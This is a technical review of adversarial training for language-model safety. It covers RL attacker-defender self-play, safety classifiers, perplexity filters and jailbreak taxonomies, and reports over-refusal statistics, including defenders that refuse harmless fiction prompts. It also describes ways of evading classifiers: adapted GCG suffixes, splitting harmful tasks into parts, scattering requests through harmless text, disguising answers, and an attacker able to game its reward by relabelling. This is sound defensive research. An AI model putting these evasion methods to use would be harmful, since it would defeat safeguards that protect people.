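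They also prove that if neither player can improve by changing strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. A defender can always refuse, which scores 0. If some prompt still produced an unsafe answer with a negative score, the attacker would use that prompt, and the defender could improve by refusing it. The theorem covers any prompt the attacker could choose, even a meaningless suffix. But it describes the equilibrium of an idealised game in which nothing restrains the attacker, whereas in training a KL penalty discourages such suffixes. X-Teaming's success rate shows how far the trained models are from that equilibrium.

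### When the attacker repeats itself

RL attackers tend to settle on the first tactic that works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. Many of them became requests about disinformation campaigns, whatever the original request had been. The share of rewrites that kept the original label also fell, to about 60%. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks.

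Liu and colleagues report another sign that self-play finds new attacks. The original model's perplexity was 24.74 on attacks from self-play, compared with 8.62 on attacks developed against the fixed defender. The higher perplexity could reflect new ideas or less fluent writing, since either can raise it.

Training an attacker against a defender that also learns does not guarantee varied attacks. In *MAGIC*, the attacker and the defender are separate models that take turns to learn. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, tested the *MAGIC* attacker on four chat models it had not trained against. At the end of training, it succeeded 14.3% of the time on average, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. The *MAGIC* attacker had apparently specialised so heavily in one opponent that it became less effective against the others.

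*DACE* divides possible attacks into 120 combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and rewards attacks from neglected combinations. It measures variety by entropy, which is highest when every combination is equally common. The reward for each attack is the increase in entropy it causes, divided by the largest increase any single attack could cause at that moment, with negative values set to zero.

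Suppose there were only two styles, and the archive held eight attacks in the first and two in the second. Another attack in the second style would raise the entropy by 0.086 and earn the full reward of 1, while another in the first would lower the entropy and earn nothing. If the archive held 800 and 200 attacks instead, another attack in the second style would raise the entropy by only about 0.001 but still earn 1. Without the division, the reward for adding to the rarer style would shrink as the archive grew.

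Late in training, the *DACE* attacker used 88% of the combinations and the *MAGIC* attacker 46%. But the entropy was nearly the same, at 72% and 71% of its maximum, so the *DACE* attacker still concentrated on some combinations. It also names its own combination, so it could game the reward by relabelling an old attack. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this with training examples and a later audit of the labels. The *DACE* attacker did become more effective against other models, succeeding 67.7% of the time on the same four.

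### When the defender forgets

A defender that trains only on the newest attacks may lose its resistance to older ones, so developers should test it against older attacks too. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail, then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. The guardrail improved mainly in the early rounds. After its third update, the attacker's second version was more successful against it than any other, including the two later versions.

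*DACE* keeps successful attacks and replays them during training. For each attack it counts the replays that succeeded, $s$, and those that failed, $f$, and estimates the danger as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack starts with one success, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. One refusal lowers this to 1/2 and a second to 2/5. *DACE* discards an attack only when the estimate is below 0.45 and based on more than two results, so one lucky refusal does not remove a new attack. It also shrinks the counts by 10% each round because old results are less informative about a defender that has since changed. It chooses which attacks to replay partly at random, which gives attacks with uncertain estimates another chance.

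### Gradient attacks as a held-out test

The next table, from *DACE*, gives attack success rates on harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the answers. *DACE* took the figures for the other methods from *MAGIC*. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that develops its own strategies.

| Model | Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 25.6% | 43.9% | 44.4% | 75.0% |
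| | Self-RedTeam | 19.4% | 22.5% | 31.9% | 66.9% |
| | MAGIC | 13.4% | 11.3% | 25.3% | 54.7% |
| | DACE | 12.2% | 10.3% | 17.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None added | 17.8% | 44.7% | 31.9% | 79.1% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 11.3% | 35.9% | 25.3% | 56.6% |
| | MAGIC | 6.3% | 22.8% | 21.9% | 30.3% |
| | DACE | 4.1% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 22.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | None added | 26.7% | 20.6% | 37.2% | 59.7% |
| | MAGIC | 16.9% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 26.6% |
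| | DACE | 5.6% | 2.2% | 7.2% | 22.8% |

Training on natural language can evidently give some protection against unnatural suffixes. None of these methods used gradient-built suffixes, yet all of them reduced the success rate of GCG. On Qwen2.5-14B, DACE lowered it from 44.7% to 7.5%. In the *MIXAT* experiment, by contrast, a model trained only on persuasive rewrites still failed against 55% of suffix attacks.

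But the GCG test looks weak. On Llama3.1-8B, requests succeeded less often with GCG suffixes than without them, even before any training. The same happened on Qwen2.5-7B after training with MAGIC or DACE. A stronger gradient attack might succeed much more often, and only the results on Qwen2.5-14B, where the suffixes consistently helped the attack, are good evidence of protection.

The models also remain vulnerable to the attacks in the other columns. Even the best version of each model failed against 23% to 43% of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks. X-Teaming succeeded on 79.1% of requests to the DACE version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 94.9% before training. DACE's attacker writes single prompts, so the defender did not train on attacks spread over several messages.

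Over-refusal changed little. The DACE models answered between 89.4% and 94.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, at most 1.6 percentage points fewer than the originals.

AutoRobust's final test trained a new attacker from scratch against the finished defender. The main results of *MAGIC* and *DACE* do not include such a test. An experiment in *DACE* suggests that testing a defender only against its training partner can greatly underestimate the risk. The *MAGIC* defender failed against 3.8% of attacks by its own training partner, 10.5% by the untrained attacker and 16.3% by the *DACE* attacker, about four times the rate against its training partner.

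### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

Self-RedTeam did better than training on fixed attacks, but that comparison combines two changes, because the self-play attacker both writes new prompts and keeps learning. Wen and colleagues separated them by freezing the attacker while it continued to write prompts. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were not what one might expect:

| Training | Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
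|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The defender resisted more harmful prompts when trained against a frozen attacker than against one that kept learning, but it also refused more harmless prompts. A model trained with no attacker also did well on harmful prompts, but it refused half of the disguised harmless ones. It seems to have treated the disguise itself as a sign of harm. Comparing the versions by attack success rate alone would therefore have favoured the wrong one.

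*AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) found a clearer robustness benefit in systems of several cooperating agents. One type of attack succeeded 12% less often after training against a learning attacker than after training against a static one, but the difference was marginal for two other types.

### CHASE and the source of the attacks

*CHASE* provides the clearest evidence that the choice of attacker matters. Markasserithodi and colleagues gave their attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, no examples of jailbreaks and told it only to rewrite a request while keeping its intent. They then trained Llama3.1-8B on about 800 of the successful rewrites and about 800 plain harmful requests.

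The defender's training had to overcome a weakness of the RL method, GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO generates several answers with rewards $r_i$ and reinforces those that score above average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO raised the refusal rate on the attacker's rewrites only from 0% to 48%. If the model complies with a disguised request in all six of its answers, every reward is 0, so GRPO has no better answer to reinforce. The researchers then sampled many answers from this half-trained model and trained the model to imitate the best refusals, along with ordinary helpful answers.

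They tested the defender with five held-out attacks on two sets of 100 requests each. Their score runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. For comparison, they repeated the whole procedure with prompts from PAIR in place of their own attacker's rewrites. Averaging their results over the two sets gives:

| Attack | No added training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on RL attacker's rewrites |
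|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The PAIR-trained model resisted PAIR very well, but its average score on the other four attacks was only 9% lower than the original model's. Training on the RL attacker's rewrites instead lowered this average by 51%. Both sets of training prompts were in natural language, so fluency can't explain the difference. The RL attacker seems to have found disguises that several other attacks also use. McFadden and colleagues similarly found that, for Android malware, RL attacks were better training material than equally feasible greedy ones.

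Some of this robustness came from over-refusal. The defender answered all 100 harmless requests in an ordinary test, but only 44.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones. It did worst on prompts about games and stories, answering 8%. Its score for general conversation also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional settings is partly justified because many jailbreaks use them. But a model that refuses fiction in general has not learned to recognise harmful intent. They give no XSTest result for the PAIR-trained model, so it is unclear how much of the 51% comes from refusing fiction in general.

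None of the gradient attacks tested succeeded. However, the researchers used ready-made GCG prompts that had not been built against their defender, so this is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker with access to its gradients.

Two more rounds reduced the average score over all five attacks from 0.27 to 0.16 and then to 0.12. In each round, the previous attacker continued training against the latest defender. By the third round, the attacker got an answer instead of a refusal in 76% of attempts, up from 51% in the first, but the answers had become vaguer and less convincing. Nobody trained an attacker against the final defender.

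### Safety classifiers

The chat models in these experiments learn from a judge, usually a safety classifier, that labels harmful answers. When the model being trained is itself a classifier, the correct labels have to come from another source, because the attacker is trying to make the classifier's own verdicts wrong.

Deng and colleagues take the label from the original text. Their generator rewrites labelled examples in English, French, German or Spanish, with separate instructions for harmful and harmless ones. It produces eight versions of each example, and the researchers add those that the classifier gets wrong to the training data. The generator then learns to favour versions that fooled the classifier over those that did not. It does this through direct preference optimisation, which is related to the reinforcement learning in Self-RedTeam but simpler, because it learns from a fixed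 batch of comparisons. The researchers retrain the classifier from scratch in every round. They also filter the generated examples, since a rewrite may no longer match the original label.

The resulting classifier, DuoGuard, has 0.5 billion parameters and averaged an F1 score of 74.9 over six English test sets, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard3. But these were ordinary test sets, and the main results include neither gradient attacks nor a new attacker. F1 also combines missed harm and false alarms, so it doesn't show whether over-refusal rose. DuoGuard may have improved mainly because it saw more French, German and Spanish. The original data were 81% English, while 87% of the examples generated in the first round were in those three languages, and scores rose most in them. Deng and colleagues prove that their game converges to an equilibrium, but the proof treats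 both players as unrestricted probability distributions, which real networks are not.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier's robustness more directly. Its attacker has a growing collection of up to 200 rewriting strategies and a rule that learns from success and failure which one to try next. The rule borrows from reinforcement learning, but the language model that writes the prompts is not trained. An attack counts only if the rewrite keeps the original intent. The classifier is an existing model, Qwen3Guard, trained further on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless prompts.

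Four other versions had the same amount of training data and computation. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts that each version caught across nine test sets.

| Training attacks | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Generated once by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Generated continually by a fixed attacker (two versions) | 90.3% and 92.5% |
| New strategies, but no feedback from the current classifier | 91.7% |
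| New strategies with feedback from the current classifier | 95.0% |

Continually generating attacks helped a little, and letting the attacker adapt to the classifier helped more. Kinds of attacks left out of training succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the classifier and 26% of the time against the final one. With a fixed set of 50 strategies, the rate was 49%. This is the best available evidence that an adapting, natural-language attacker can make a safety classifier more robust to attacks it has not seen. However, the nine test sets contain ready-made prompts, and the main results don't include a gradient attack against the classifier.

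Over-refusal did not rise. The final classifier passed 97.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 80.0% of another difficult set. This depended on disguising the harmless training prompts. When Qi and colleagues left them undisguised, the pass rate on the second set dropped to 59.0%, and when they removed harmless prompts from training, it dropped to 25.0%. Both changes made the classifier catch more harmful prompts, as training without an attacker had done for the chat model in *MAGIC*. The harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke needless refusals, so they probably helped on tests of the same kind.

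A defence model in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) also worked as a safety classifier without further training. It blocked every attack by Jailbreak-R1, an RL attacker that was not used in its development. But the test used only prompts that had already jailbroken an unprotected chat model. These prompts had not been adapted to the classifier, so an attacker that can adapt its prompts may get some past it.

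### Company reports

Companies have described similar training against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that it had used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser, and had then trained the agent on the resulting attacks. Google's 2025 paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes fine-tuning Gemini on automatically generated attacks. Both accounts show that developers consider this training practical for widely used products. They are weak evidence on feasible edits, because a hidden instruction need not preserve the meaning of any original text.

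### The missing comparison with gradient training

The closest published comparison of RL and gradient attacks for adversarial training used chat models. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam, which trains against RL attacks, with LLM-LAT, which trains against gradient attacks on the model's internal activations. LLM-LAT eliminated nearly all harmful answers, but it also reduced the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the models answered, from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Self-RedTeam versions answered about 95% and 96%, respectively.

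Training against the RL attacker comes out far ahead here, but the gradient-trained model refuses almost everything, so it is a poor representative of gradient training. In *MIXAT*, two versions of the closely related Llama3-8B still answered most of XSTest's harmless prompts after the same kind of activation training, so the 0.4% may reflect the settings more than the method. The two methods also differ in their losses and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fluent attacks or of reinforcement learning.

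## Do people who attack safety classifiers have to write fluently and keep the meaning?

The RL attackers in these experiments usually received less reward for garbled text or for changing what a request asked for. But people who attack safety classifiers can send any text the system accepts, and a jailbreak works for them if it gets past the classifier and produces a useful answer. Fluency matters when a person will read the text or a filter removes unnatural text first. Keeping the meaning matters more, because a request that has changed too much no longer produces the answer they want.

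### Attackers who choose their own input

Research on adversarial examples often hands the attacker an input and allows small changes to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether real attackers work this way. They distinguished five limits on what an attacker may submit:

| Limit | What it requires | Example |
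|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | The content survives, however visible the change | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | The input looks or sounds genuine to people | An advert with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | The input carries a certain kind of content or function | Spam, malware |
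| No limit | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and could not find one. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for instance, will put up with a cropped picture. Spammers can write a message from scratch. The researchers also consider it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen program.

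The paper predates modern chatbots, but jailbreaks seem closest to spam and malware, because any prompt will do if the answer contains what the attacker wants. An attacker limited to fluent edits that keep the meaning has to both preserve the content and avoid suspicion, which is a tighter limit than most spammers or malware authors face.

An attacker with this much freedom can also submit an unmodified input and hope the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It becomes easier when adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs, as it did for the raw-byte malware detector trained on files that no longer run.

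### Who reads the text?

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about text. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still offend people, and odd spelling does little to prevent that. They therefore prioritize fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and needing few attempts, and treat small edits and fluent wording as secondary. They also assume that attackers see only whether a message got through.

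To imitate such attackers, they wrote ROCKET, which makes simple changes such as misspellings and irrelevant extra words. These are some of the results against a hate-speech detector:

| Attack | Changes | Attack success | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Synonyms | 9.9% | 107 |
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 10.4% | 78 |
| ROCKET | Misspellings and extra words | 72.4% | 19 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | Misspellings | 85.4% | 22 |

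A developer who tested this detector only with synonyms would have greatly overestimated its robustness. Dyrmishi and colleagues had classified misspellings as unrealistic, but a filter without a spelling checker has to handle them. On fake reviews, an attack that takes replacement words from a language model succeeded more often than ROCKET (43.0% compared with 38.7%), though it needed about seven times as many queries. No attack succeeded on more than 2.2% of spam emails.

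Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) emphasise that some attacks have to convince people as well as a filter. A fake review fails if readers can see that a computer altered it, and security courses teach people to look for language errors in phishing emails. Tonni and colleagues collected suspicion ratings on a scale because a single typo may look like an honest mistake, while a string of strange synonyms does not.

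Both positions can be right because they concern different attacks. In a jailbreak, a chat model reads the prompt, and the person who sent it sees the answer. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't check the inputs to a language model, so attackers gain little by hiding their changes. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget rather than how noticeable the changes can be. Attackers may still have some reason to hide their changes if a company reviews suspicious conversations, since a strange prompt could attract attention.

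### What a jailbreak has to preserve

If a safety classifier checks both prompts and answers, the attacker needs a prompt $p$ that meets two conditions:

$$C\big(p, M(p)\big) = \text{harmless} \qquad \text{and} \qquad U\big(M(p)\big) \ge u$$

Here $M(p)$ is the chat model's answer, $C$ is the classifier's verdict, $U$ measures how useful the answer is to the attacker, and $u$ is the lowest usefulness the attacker will accept. Neither condition requires the prompt to resemble an earlier one. Researchers can run altered malware to check that it still works, and here they can grade the answer instead.

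In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic paid people to attack a chat model whose classifiers were meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points for relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards.

The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues later gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model without safety training, and only about 16% produced answers that met the threshold. They think the rate was low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions. An attacker who rewords a request until it is harmless may get it past a classifier,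 but usually won't get the answer they wanted.

Some participants split a harmful task into parts that look harmless on their own, while the attack as a whole keeps its purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways around the same kind of system. One scatters pieces of a request through harmless material, and the other makes the model disguise its answer. The prompts don't have to resemble natural requests.

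But these disguises tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. One attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about 85%. Cunningham and colleagues take the difference between the attacks as a warning that attackers can probably find disguises that weaken the model less.

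The damage matters more to an attacker who needs many answers. The best participant in the earlier test got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. At that rate, if a process has ten independent steps and each requires such an answer, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This simplifies a calculation by Sharma and colleagues, who also allow for partial answers. An attacker who can retry failed steps would do better.

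### Perplexity filters

A developer can make fluency matter by filtering out unnatural text before it reaches the model. The equivalent constraint for programs is called robustness to preprocessing. Jain and colleagues tested filters that reject a prompt if a language model finds it too hard to predict. They set the threshold so that every plain harmful request in their dataset passed, and the filters still caught at least 99% of prompts with adversarial suffixes generated by GCG on each of five chat models.

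They then tried an attack that takes the filter into account by minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

The loss $L_{\text{target}}$ falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, $L_{\text{ppl}}$ falls as the prompt becomes more predictable, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha = 0.1$, almost all the attacks passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only 20% passed one that checked ten tokens at a time. With larger values of $\alpha$, the attack succeeded less often than the plain request.

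Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. Their filter uses counts of neighbouring token pairs from a trillion tokens of text. It rejects a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens is too improbable, with a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They adapted several attacks to this filter and averaged the success rates over ten chat models:

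| Attack | How it works | Success without filter | Success when adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for tokens inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided search for a suffix | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten jailbreaks | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the prompt | 13% | 13% |

The filter stopped the original PRS and GCG attacks, but adapting them restored most of their success. The adapted versions still did better than PAIR, which produces fluent prompts. PRS also uses a template, so its success may not come from unnatural tokens alone.

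The two studies differ partly because Boreiko and colleagues used stronger attacks and a looser limit. Their filter also requires much less than fluency. For example, every neighbouring pair of words in "on the other hand it is a lot of the same time" is common, but the whole makes no sense.

Perplexity filters do little against attacks that use readable text. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one whose text was readable. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the BEAST attack raised the highest perplexity within a text in only 2 of 21 cases. The paper describes such filters as useful alongside other defences but impractical on their own.

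### Unusual but harmless prompts

Jain and colleagues' ten-token filter rejected about 9% of harmless prompts on average, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the chat model. Boreiko and colleagues' limit rejects about 0.1%. Out of a million harmless prompts, the first would reject about 89,000 and the second about 1,000. If 100 jailbreaks were mixed in with those million prompts, even the looser filter would reject at least ten harmless prompts for every jailbreak it caught.

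Some people would face more of these errors than others. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity. Text written in dialect probably has high perplexity too if the language model learned mostly from standard spelling.

According to *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026), trained detectors also often find it harder to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts in languages with little training data. The paper's training set of 3,471 examples in 11 languages was built by translating English prompts and keeping the translations that preserved the intent. A developer who uses this approach doesn't have to treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of an attack.

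Developers therefore have good reason to keep a perplexity filter loose. Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them. Either way, if the classifier has trained only on fluent attacks, some prompts will be ordinary enough to pass the filter but stranger than anything in the training data. The adapted versions of GCG and PRS may well be among them.

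### Jailbreaks that people share

Studies of collected prompts show what some users try. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) examined 78 prompts from a jailbreak website. *Do Anything Now* (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023, including 1,405 that platform users had identified as jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 had created at least one jailbreak.

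According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), people on one such site, JailbreakChat, uploaded reusable templates that could get around a model's safety training when combined with a harmful request, and other users voted on whether they worked. A template can leave the request unchanged and surround it with other text, so it differs from a paraphrase even when both are fluent. This may be why, in *MIXAT*, training on persuasive rewrites left Zephyr-7B vulnerable to human-written templates.

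Researchers have paid most attention to a different kind of attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, found GCG in 376 papers, more than any other attack. It also estimates that about 18% of newly reported attacks belong to a type missing from its classification, so any fixed list of attacks soon becomes incomplete.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-message jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms by how they get around a model's safeguards. The benchmark includes attacks from all eight categories, but not yet from every mechanism. A test limited to paraphrases would probably miss many of these attacks.

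Public collections are also biased, towards prompts that people can reuse and are willing to share. Much of the material dates from 2023, and serious attackers may keep their methods private. The people Anthropic paid to attack its classifiers reported many techniques, including role-play, gradual escalation over several messages, encoded text and text inside images. Only some of these involve fluent writing.

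### How Anthropic trains and tests its classifiers

Language models write much of the training data for Constitutional Classifiers. The models follow a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, to produce harmful and harmless prompts and answers. Sharma and colleagues then translate, paraphrase and disguise these texts in ways that should preserve their meaning. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and ask it to write new attacks. This model follows instructions, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack its browser agent.

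The training thus involves preserving meaning, but it doesn't generally require natural wording. Using more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust. In an automated test with jailbreaks held out from training, a system with improved classifiers refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

The test with human attackers used an earlier prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it. None of their 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all questions in a field. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable. The improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%, but the human attackers had not targeted it.

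Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the classifier that read only prompts with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. A disguised answer is easier to recognise when the classifier also reads the instructions for the disguise. To reduce costs, their final system first applies a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the chat model's internal activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Human attackers tested each system with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

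| System | Computing cost of the classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain, although people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the previous generation's rate of 0.019. The comparison is also weaker because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. Experts outside the payment programme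 found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%, but they themselves measured 0.073% for the previous generation.

### Testing beyond the chosen constraints

Defences with reported attack success rates near zero have often failed against attackers who adapted to them, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Testing only within a chosen set of constraints carries a similar risk. If a perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ lies inside a larger set $\mathcal{S}'$, then

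$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}'} L(x')$$

Fluent edits are a subset of all possible inputs, so even a perfect search among them gives only a lower limit on the damage an unrestricted attacker could do.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to fool it with small pixel changes. When they altered only the background and left the digits clearly legible, its robust accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack that drew a random line across the image needed a median of six attempts to fool the classifier.

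They also describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a model seems more robust to an attacker with more options. This means the attack was too weak, because the attacker could have ignored the extra options. In the suffix test in *DACE*, for example, adding GCG suffixes made requests to the original Llama3.1-8B less successful.
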